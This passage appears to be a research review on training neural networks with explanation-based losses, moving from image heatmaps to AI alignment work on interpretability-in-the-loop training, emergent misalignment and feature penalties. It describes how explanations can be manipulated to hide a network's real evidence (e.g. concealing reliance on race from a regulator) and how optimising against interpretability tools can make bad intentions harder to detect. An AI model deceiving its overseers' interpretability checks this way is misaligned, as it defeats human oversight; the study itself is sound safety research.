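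$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|R(x_i)-m\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the heatmap for image $i$, $d$ is its number of cells and $m$ is a fixed mask. This is an ordinary attribution loss, except that the mask marks a frame around the edge of the picture, where there is usually little to recognise. With Grad-CAM as the heatmap, the results on ImageNet's validation images were:

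| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Heatmaps that moved to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The last column counts heatmaps that came within a preset distance of the mask, in a random sample of 10,000 images.

These networks had probably not learned to recognise streetcars from the edges of photographs. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained slightly differently, by penalising attribution wherever the original heatmap was brightest. When they altered pixels in the order given by the original heatmap, the predictions of the old and new networks deteriorated almost identically, so the new network still depended on roughly the same pixels as the old one. Altering pixels in the order given by the new heatmap did less damage than using a random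 order, so the new heatmap was worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered.

They also trained a network that predicts income so that its explanations gave no attribution to race or sex, at essentially the same accuracy. A regulator who relied on those explanations would see no sign that the network used either one. To find out whether the network still used race, the regulator would have to change the race in each record and run the network again.

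These experiments show that, at least for Grad-CAM, a map can improve without a change in the evidence the network uses. They don't show that attribution losses usually fail. A network trained to highlight an empty frame has to keep using its old evidence to stay accurate, whereas a network trained to highlight a gull can satisfy the loss by using the gull. Whether it does that or keeps its old evidence and changes only the map depends on which is easier to learn.

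Some heatmaps are harder to manipulate than others. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of VGG19's top-five accuracy to get a convincingly misplaced SmoothGrad map, probably because SmoothGrad averages many gradients. Checking with a second method can also expose the manipulation. When they moved VGG19's Grad-CAM maps to the frame, only 5.8% of the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, moved there too. This check is unreliable, since in other cases manipulating one method's maps also changed the maps from other methods.

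### Better maps without better generalisation

Researchers who use attribution losses aren't trying to deceive anyone, so results with correctly placed masks matter more. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with several penalties and tested them on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

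The first task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer, and in the test images that position was reversed. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images in the wrong order. Penalties that moved attribution to the crosses also improved the score, as expected from the four premises.

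On chest X-rays the pattern broke down. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with the condition came from one of two hospital collections. The target region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive images showed the chest from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The target regions were boxes around the pneumonia. The test images reversed both correlations. "Overlap" below is the overlap between the input-gradient map and the target region, where 1 is perfect, and all figures are averages over ten runs:

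| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only images with the outside scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff uses the target region but no heatmap. It shows the network each image twice, once whole and once with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises the difference between the late activations:

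$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2 .$$

On pneumonia it raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its heatmaps matched the boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask's heatmaps matched the boxes best, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues conclude that a heatmap is a poor guide to whether a network will generalise.

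Their conclusion slightly understates GradMask's effect. With the correlation reversed, an AUROC of 0.20 means that the network mostly followed the shortcut, so a rise to 0.49 suggests that it relied on the shortcut much less, even if it learned little about pneumonia instead. The heatmaps didn't measure this change well. When the researchers made the maps by covering parts of the image instead of using gradients, GradMask's overlap was 0.08, the same as for ordinary training.

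Two facts help explain the mismatch. The direction of the X-ray changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so a box around the pneumonia still contains the shortcut. A convolutional filter that learned a texture inside the box will also respond to similar textures outside it. This may be why networks trained only on images with scrambled backgrounds still had attribution outside the box when given whole images.

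The training sets were small and the shifts were severe, and Viviano and colleagues caution against concluding that heatmaps and generalisation are never related. The results with the crosses show that they can be related when the shortcut is a separate object.

### Random regions in visual question answering

Even when an attribution loss improves accuracy on shifted data, the annotations may not be responsible. Any penalty makes it harder for a network to fit its training set, which can by itself reduce the network's reliance on a shortcut. A control for this is to repeat the training with meaningless regions in place of the annotated ones.

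In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on HINT, the ranking loss of Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, and on self-critical reasoning (SCR), a related method. SCR penalises a model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. They tested the models on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Without either loss, the model answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly.

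| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as important by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Importance reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training the model to focus on the wrong image regions worked as well as training it to focus on the right ones. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

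Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions altogether and trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual loss:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\mathrm{BCE}(P,\mathbf 0).$$

Here BCE is binary cross-entropy, $P$ holds the model's scores for all answers, and $A$ holds the correct scores. For an answer whose correct score is 1, the two terms sum to $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=0.5$. The extra term therefore penalizes confidence whether or not the answer is right. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training set raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

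All these methods also lowered the model's accuracy on its training questions; with HINT, it fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a dataset where the same answers are common in training and test, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties work by making the model rely less on which answers are common. Quintin Pope, reviewing the paper for the Alignment Forum, guesses that random regions help by keeping the model's gradients small, which makes its behaviour smoother. The zero-answer loss works without a gradient penalty, though, so weaker fitting to the training data explains more of the results.

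By Shrestha and colleagues' measure, the models trained on human regions based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than the other versions did. The share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR, and these models were no more accurate than the other versions.

The shortcut in this test is in the question. A model can answer "yellow" to every question about bananas without using the image, so a random penalty can disrupt the shortcut as well as a precise one. When the shortcut is in the image, such as a lake behind a gull, the choice of region should matter more, because a random mask would often leave the lake unpenalized. ALIGN's results with brightness masks showed that researchers still need to run the control.

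### When the content of the region matters

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, designed a method that passes the control. VisFIS combines four objectives, and their names recur in later work:

- **Sufficiency** trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give every answer the same probability when those regions are missing.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution outside the important regions.
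- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the model's attributions and the human ones.

The first two are region-based augmentation and the last two are attribution losses, computed from the plain gradient. The table shows accuracy on test questions with a shifted mix of answers, using one model on three datasets:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
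| VisFIS with the annotated regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Training with random regions now made the model worse than ordinary training, so the gain depended on what the regions marked. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, whose computer-generated scenes come with exact masks, but it shrank from 7.0 points to 1.1 with a stronger model.

On CLEVR-XAI, sufficiency training raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.1 points with the annotated regions and by 2.3 points with randomly selected regions, so part of the benefit of augmentation did not depend on the annotations. Alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points, more than any other single objective. An attribution loss can therefore work when the annotations are precise and the inputs are a short list of detected objects instead of thousands of pixels.

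Ying and colleagues also used 4 million test predictions to examine why supervision helps. They grouped the explanations by faithfulness, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation closely matched the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it matched least. For unfaithful explanations, this match, called plausibility, had essentially no relationship with accuracy. They infer that supervision helps by making faithful explanations more plausible.

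The pattern fits the premise that a map must show the evidence a model uses before improving the map can help. But it is a correlation across predictions, and an easy question may produce both a good explanation and a right answer. The averages also fit this account poorly. The full VisFIS model was the most accurate, yet its explanations had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human ones, against 0.29 for the ordinary model. The tests of whether models were "right for the right reasons" also didn't help predict accuracy on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy alone predicted it with a correlation of 0.863, and adding those tests gave 0.852.

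Incorrect annotations may have hidden some of the value of the older methods. The models in these studies receive a list of objects from a detector, which makes mistakes. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detector correctly described all the relevant objects for only 30% of their GQA training questions. A model might therefore learn to answer a question about a cow from a region that the detector has labelled as something else. Matching objects by position alone also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, although only 2.6 had the right content.

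Reich and Schultz corrected the object lists in the training set and tested on questions whose lists were already complete. VisFIS raised shifted accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% with the corrections, but only from 55.9% to 57.6% without them. HINT, which had lowered accuracy by 1.1 points before the corrections, raised it by 1.6 after them. Correcting the lists without using any grounding method added 6.6 points, slightly more than VisFIS added on top. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where people had marked regions by sharpening a blurred picture. The VQA-HAT questions need more common sense, and it is less clear which objects they depend on.

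### Three shortcuts and four measures

None of these studies measured the heatmap and the evidence separately for several kinds of image shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, did so with a dataset they built for the purpose. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a background photograph from CIFAR-10, and the task is to name the clothing. The exact outline of the item serves as the target region. They added one of three shortcuts:

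- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a type of background, such as ships, that tends to go with a type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test set, it matched in 10%, which is the chance rate for ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They applied the four VisFIS objectives separately and then together, with five training runs for each penalty weight. The attribution losses used the input gradient, so the results are only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM losses.

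They tested whether each network stayed accurate when the shortcut was random, whether it relied on the clothing or the shortcut, whether its heatmap covered the clothing, and whether the heatmap was faithful.

To measure reliance directly, they showed the network the clothing on a plain background, then the shortcut without the clothing, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{object}}-A_{\text{shortcut}} .$$

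A network that used only the shortcut would do well on the second set of images and badly on the first. Because this measure doesn't depend on heatmaps, it can reveal when training has improved the heatmap but not the evidence the network uses.

Plausibility was the share of attribution inside the outline, computed with six methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. For faithfulness, they altered the pixels in order of attribution, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and recorded after each of $n$ steps whether the network still predicted the same class:

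$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(L_i-M_i\big),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^{3}.$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after step $i$ when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same when the least relevant pixels are removed first. If the map is faithful, the prediction changes early in the first case and late in the second, which gives a high score. The weights $w_i$ make the early steps count most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the eleventh 0.125.

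Attribution losses raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective, which trains the network on the clothing alone, improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It also shifted $\Phi$ towards the clothing most reliably. Training the network to be uncertain without the clothing rarely helped.

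These figures are somewhat generous because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each objective by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. Each figure therefore comes from the best of five settings, and the attribution losses still gained little.

The benefit depended on the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone worked best against the coloured square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because the outline excludes both. The tint also covers the clothing, so removing the background does not remove it. All the objectives had weaker and less consistent effects on the tint, and the attribution losses were more competitive with augmentation in that case. When there was no shortcut or its correlation was weak, none of the objectives helped much. Accuracy often fell on test images that kept the shortcut, as expected if the network relies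 on it less.

The attribution losses clearly improved gradient-based heatmaps, but maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less, and less consistently. If the network had come to rely more on the clothing, covering the clothing should have had a correspondingly larger effect. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are coarser than gradients, which may explain some of the gap, but the small gains in accuracy also suggest that the heatmaps improved more than the evidence the network used.

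One ResNet18 had learned from images with a square that matched the label 95% of the time. With all four objectives combined, it became more accurate on images with random squares, relied more on the clothing and less on the square, and produced heatmaps that covered the clothing better. But its faithfulness score fell with every explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the heatmap more than it changed the network's behaviour. The ordinary network's heatmap could be highly faithful because it highlighted the square, which the network used. Optimising a heatmap during training can therefore make it reflect the network's evidence less well.

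The faithfulness score is too erratic to support this argument alone. Training on the clothing, which does not use heatmaps, also lowered the score in several settings, including one where reliance and accuracy both improved. The direct measure of reliance is better evidence, but it also uses altered images, which gives sufficiency training an advantage because the network has already been trained on clothing against a plain background. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts does not have this problem, and it also favoured sufficiency training.

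The vision transformer's results were similar overall, but it started out stronger and had less room to improve. Because the images are artificial, the effect sizes may not carry over to X-rays or photographs.

### An attribution loss on masked images

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared an attribution loss with two kinds of augmentation that used the same object masks, and the attribution loss had the highest average accuracy.

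Their method divides each image into 50 regions and searches for a small set $S$ that supports the prediction. It scores a set by how confident the network is with that set alone, and how much confidence it loses without it:

$$F(S)=p(y\mid x_S)+1-p(y\mid x_{\setminus S}).$$

During training, one term lowers the top region's score if that region falls outside the object mask. A second term limits the contribution of later regions outside the mask. Both terms apply only to images the network already classifies correctly and confidently.

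Suppose the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the lake alone and 0.2 for the image without the lake. The lake's score is 0.9 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.7. To lower this score, the network must give "waterbird" a lower probability for the lake alone or a higher one for the image without it. The loss acts on the network's predictions for altered images, as region-based augmentation does, and the heatmap only selects which alterations to use. The network can't lower the loss by reshaping a gradient or moving activations between cells, though it could still learn to treat masked images differently from whole ones.

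One of the two controls sometimes replaced the background with a uniform fill. The other pasted the object onto a background from another training image. Neither used a heatmap. The table gives accuracy on ordinary validation images, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset and network | No masks | Background removed | Background swapped | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
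| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The attribution loss averaged 68.6%, compared with 67.6% for removing backgrounds and 67.4% for swapping them. It beat both controls in three of the six settings, but most of its lead comes from the last two rows. In the ViT row, the attribution loss gained only 0.4 points over training without masks, and augmentation did worse than training without masks. The lead in that row is therefore due more to augmentation hurting performance than to the loss improving it.

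These controls show that the gains didn't come merely from having masks or showing the network altered images, but they don't test whether the network stopped using a shortcut. The background still helps the network classify ordinary validation images, so augmentation that discourages its use can lower accuracy. The attribution loss is more selective because it doesn't act on images whose leading evidence already lies inside the mask. Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy after breaking the link between shortcut and label, so both studies can be right.

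Chen and colleagues treat the masks as incomplete guidance and say that overlap between a heatmap and a mask doesn't establish that the object caused the prediction. They also tested the heatmaps with methods not used in training, and the overlap improved over training without masks in five of six comparisons. On ResNet-101, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the object in 48.9% of images, up from 37.9%, but two older attribution losses reached 48.9% and 48.3%.

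A small experiment also tested the attribution loss on a model that operates a phone by tapping the screen. Taps succeeded 89.2% of the time with the attribution loss, 87.7% with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct taps, 86.2% with augmentation using the same target boxes, and 84.6% with ordinary training. These percentages match 58, 57, 56 and 55 successes in 65 attempts. If the test was that small, each method beat the next by a single tap. Each result also comes from only one training run.

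The search is expensive. Training took between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long per pass through the data as training without masks.

### Remedies that use no explanations

Neither study compared its losses with methods that need no regions. One of the simplest is last-layer retraining, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed. The idea is that an ordinary network usually learns features for both the bird and the lake, and its errors come mainly from how it weights them. The user keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one, on a small set of images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

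The linear example from the section on training losses shows why this can work. There, $x_1$ measured the bird with noise of variance 1 and $x_2$ measured the lake exactly. If the lake is unrelated to the label in the new images, the average squared error is

$$(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=0$. A penalty on the lake's gradient approached these same weights, but reached them only as its strength grew without limit. Balanced images remove the reason to use the lake, whereas a penalty has to keep working against it. With a small sample the lake's weight would be close to zero and not exactly zero.

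Retraining the last layer can't separate what the earlier layers have combined. If a late feature responds to the sum of bird and lake, no weight on that feature will keep one and drop the other. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical and other data and found that it can raise accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Neither higher worst-group accuracy nor a better heatmap therefore proves that the evidence a network uses has changed completely.

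Balancing the whole training set goes further, because the earlier layers also learn from the balanced data. In Viviano and colleagues' experiment on enlarged hearts, an ordinary network trained on data with no link between hospital and disease reached an AUROC of 0.93. When the training data contained that link, the best of the other methods reached 0.77. This comparison overstates the benefit of balancing, since the 0.93 comes from a balanced test set and the 0.77 from one with the correlation reversed. The doctor and nurse classifier is clearer evidence, since it improved with more balanced data and the same loss.

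The choice between these remedies depends largely on what people can supply. Last-layer retraining needs no outlines, but it needs images in which the shortcut fails, and someone has to know what the shortcut is to balance them. Attribution losses and region-based augmentation need outlines, but they can work even when the collection has no such images, for example when every gull is on water. In that situation, Rao and colleagues' energy loss raised worst-group accuracy, though only to 56.1%.

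The advantage is smaller in practice because users of attribution losses often need images without the shortcut anyway. Yang tuned a penalty on such images, and Dembinsky and colleagues used accuracy on them to choose theirs. Anyone with enough of these images to choose a penalty could also use them to retrain the last layer, so last-layer retraining is the natural baseline for any claim that heatmaps improved the training.

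## Explanations as a training signal in AI alignment

Last-layer retraining requires images in which the shortcut fails. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, comparable examples are often missing. A language model may give honest answers because it learned to be honest, or because honest answers happened to score well in training, and its developers may have no example in which these would lead to different answers. Many alignment proposals therefore use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's inner workings, to guide training. Heatmap training is a simple version of this approach that researchers can already test.

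### Heatmaps as a testbed

Quintin Pope made this argument in 2022, in the same review that discussed the random-region experiment. Alignment proposals usually rely on tools that trace a model's internal computations. Heatmaps are much cruder, but at the time they were efficient enough to supervise a whole training run, while the tracing tools were not. Pope expected that any tracing tool efficient enough for this would be imperfect too. Researchers could therefore use experiments with heatmaps to learn how to train models with explanations that are sometimes wrong, even if nobody ever used heatmaps for alignment.

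Pope's main conclusion from the literature was that it probably helps to train the network to fit its explanation method. If a heatmap is right, disturbing the regions it ranks low should matter less than disturbing those it ranks high, and a loss can ask for this directly. With $H$ for the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a simple version is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x\odot H)\big),$$

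where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The second term is small when the highlighted pixels alone lead to the same prediction as the whole image. It is just as small for a network that highlights the lake and uses the lake, so it can make a heatmap more faithful but can't select the intended evidence. Someone still has to correct the heatmap, and the correction should then have more effect on the network.

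Pope's evidence included VisFIS and saliency-guided Q-networks, a method for agents that learn to act from images. The method trains the agent's estimate of future reward to depend only on highly ranked pixels, and trains the network to predict its own heatmap. The agents performed so much better on altered images that Pope suspected a confounder. Later evidence is mixed. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained on the clothing alone, heatmaps sometimes became less faithful, but they used human outlines rather than the network's own heatmaps, so their work tests the idea only indirectly.

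*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for text. Its model, Steerling-8B, trains with extra losses that tie part of its internal representation to known concepts and keep that part separate from the rest. A late stage of training lowered the separation loss by 19%, made the model easier to steer through its concepts, and restored abilities it had lost earlier. That stage also changed the training data and several other settings, so the contribution of the separation loss is unclear.

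### Penalising the only useful features

Pope also proposed a way to measure how well an explanation method holds up as a training signal:

1. Take a classification dataset and mark every feature that could help with the task.
2. Train a network with a penalty on attribution to the marked features, and raise the penalty until the heatmaps give them almost none.
3. Measure how far accuracy has fallen.

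The marks cover every useful feature, so a network that ignores the marked features can only guess. If accuracy stays high, the network must still be using them in a way that the explanation method doesn't detect. A larger fall in accuracy therefore indicates a more robust method.

If a penalty brings a linear model's input gradient to zero, the model no longer depends on the penalized inputs. The same penalty could leave much of that dependence in place in a deep network, because the output can barely change when any training image changes slightly, while the network still classifies all of the images correctly.

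Heo and colleagues' experiments with misplaced heatmaps come close to this test. Misplacing VGG19's SmoothGrad maps reduced accuracy far more than misplacing its Grad-CAM maps, so by Pope's criterion SmoothGrad would be the more robust method on that network. The comparison is rough because the two results use different measures of accuracy, and because the experiments aimed to produce a particular heatmap rather than to remove attribution from everything useful.

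Accuracy can also fall because the penalty disrupts training. Ross and colleagues found that a far too strong gradient penalty left their network guessing, even though useful features remained. An explanation method whose penalty had only this effect would wrongly look robust. One control would be to apply the same penalty to irrelevant features. If accuracy fell by 35 points with the useful features marked and by 5 with the irrelevant ones marked, only 30 points would count in the method's favour. The test needs artificial images, since nobody can mark everything that might help to classify a photograph. It is also a worst case, because ordinary heatmap training still lets the network learn from the gull.

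### Interpretability as a held-out test

The main objection to training on explanations is that they can then no longer be relied on to check the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that interpretability should work like a test set for alignment. He recommends great caution about training production models directly on interpretability outputs, because this destroys the check's independence. He also warns against consulting the check too often while adjusting one training run, since every adjustment leaks a little information about the test into the training.

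Information leaks much more slowly through model selection than through direct training on explanations. Choosing the best of 16 training runs by their explanations passes on at most $\log_2 16=4$ bits, whereas an attribution loss supplies a gradient for every weight at every step. The sugar beet experiment used both methods, computing a penalty from gradients and using heatmaps to choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

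Others reject the practice more firmly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. They worry that penalising a bad intention when a tool detects it removes some bad intentions but makes the remaining ones harder to detect.

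Byrnes agrees with them about straightforward training of language models, but defends research on systems that keep beliefs and desires separate and update them differently. If a tool reads the beliefs and its output changes only the desires, no gradient directly trains the beliefs to look different. In a later correction, Byrnes adds that trial-and-error learning could still come to favour plans that the tool happens to miss.

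The image experiments support the objection in part. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, the kind of heatmap used in training improved more than the others, which made it a poorer check. But GradMask reduced a network's reliance on a shortcut, so a heatmap penalty can both change the evidence a network uses and weaken the heatmap as a check.

### Training with internal features

Most recent experiments with language models work on internal activations instead of heatmaps. Several address emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

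Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. As Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, it ablates, or removes, the representation of an unwanted concept. If the concept corresponds to a direction $d$ of length 1 in the activations $h$, removing it means passing on

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d .$$

Ablation edits the representation instead of penalising a readout of it, so the model can't lower a penalty by changing how the concept appears in the readout. In the linear bird-and-lake model, removing the lake feature $x_2$ during training leaves the score as $w_1x_1$. The error then no longer depends on $w_2$, so $w_2$ keeps its earlier value. Ablation therefore stops the model from learning to rely more on the lake, but unlike a penalty, it doesn't undo existing reliance, which returns when the feature is restored.

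Ablation can also miss part of the concept. Suppose a third feature, $x_3$, also measures the lake exactly, and the bird feature is noisy as before. The average squared error is then $(1-w_1-w_3)^2+w_1^2$, which is smallest at $w_1=0$ and $w_3=1$, so the model still uses the lake, through $x_3$. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly argues that if a concept's direction is removed from the training gradient but the data require the concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it. Goodfire therefore advises "not fighting backprop", which means choosing interventions that don't oppose what the model learns from the data.

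*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT achieves a better trade-off than stopping training early, but needs interpretability work for each model. Early stopping is still a strong baseline, because in the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the narrow task before it did.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty on selected features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 examples from one domain, such as incorrect financial advice. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They first looked for features that differed most between the original model and a misaligned one. They kept a feature only if pushing the original model along it produced misaligned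 answers and pushing the misaligned model the other way reduced them. This step matters because the ability to decode a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

For features that grow stronger with misalignment, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model during training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If the original value is 0.2, a value of 0.5 adds 0.09 to the loss and a value of 0.1 adds nothing. Features that weaken with misalignment get the mirror image of this penalty.

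Ustaomeroglu and Qu used financial advice to find the features, then applied the penalty in six domains. At a high setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, but incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. Language models judged the answers to separate test questions, so the result doesn't depend on the penalised features. With much longer training, the misalignment could return, apparently through other features or layers.

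In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features to reward good behaviour. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot false claims and to judge whether a correction fixes them. They then used the judging probes as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct itself. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

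The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the probes while the model answers rather than from training.

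### Auditing with a different tool

Goodfire answers the test-set objection by proposing to train with one set of interpretability tools and audit with another. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, but an audit happens once, before release, so it can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire concedes that the tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. Heatmap methods have the same problem. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, manipulating one method's maps sometimes changed another's.

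One reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a discussion Satya Benson started, objects that training pressure moves into the parts of the model nobody understands. The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* is consistent with that objection. The returning misalignment was also visible in the model's answers, which is a good reason to include behaviour in the audit.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes training with a linear probe that detects whether a model relied on a hint, then using a separate measure to check that the gains were not artefacts of the probe. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the frozen one, so this amount of training had not made the probes less reliable. But the same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and graded the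 final answers, so a systematic mistake in its labels could have affected both the probes and the grades.

Bhalla and colleagues found a case in which training did weaken a tool. They computed a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests, and added it during training to strengthen refusals. Afterwards, adding the same direction had less effect on the model. A direction recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than the original had been before training, but the drop was smaller. Subtracting a concept's score from the reward worked more consistently, which suggests that editing representations isn't always gentler than using a readout.

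An edit can also change behavior it did not target. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to reduce how much of the trait the model learns, and removes it afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering against hallucination left the measured trait at 77.3%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, raised that rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. Each figure comes from a single run, but checking only the target trait and general ability would have missed both effects.

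### From image regions to concepts

Pope's remark about cost is out of date, because Bhalla and colleagues used internal features to shape the training of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Such work can still use the controls from heatmap research, with random directions or features in a language model taking the place of the random regions used in visual question answering. These methods should also be compared with simple alternatives such as early stopping, just as image methods should be compared with last-layer retraining.

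Internal features can also capture distinctions that a heatmap can't. For example, separate features for a nurse's hair and cap would distinguish the two networks whose heatmaps were identical. But the features are not always that separate. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, it often used fewer tables and emojis too. A mask that covers too much has a similar effect, but anyone can check a mask against the photograph, whereas a concept such as honesty has no comparable outline to check against.

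The direct test of reliance is the hardest part to transfer from image classifiers to language models. Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on the background by pasting a gull onto a forest and seeing whether the prediction changes, but it is harder to replace a language model's reason for giving an honest answer while leaving everything else the same.
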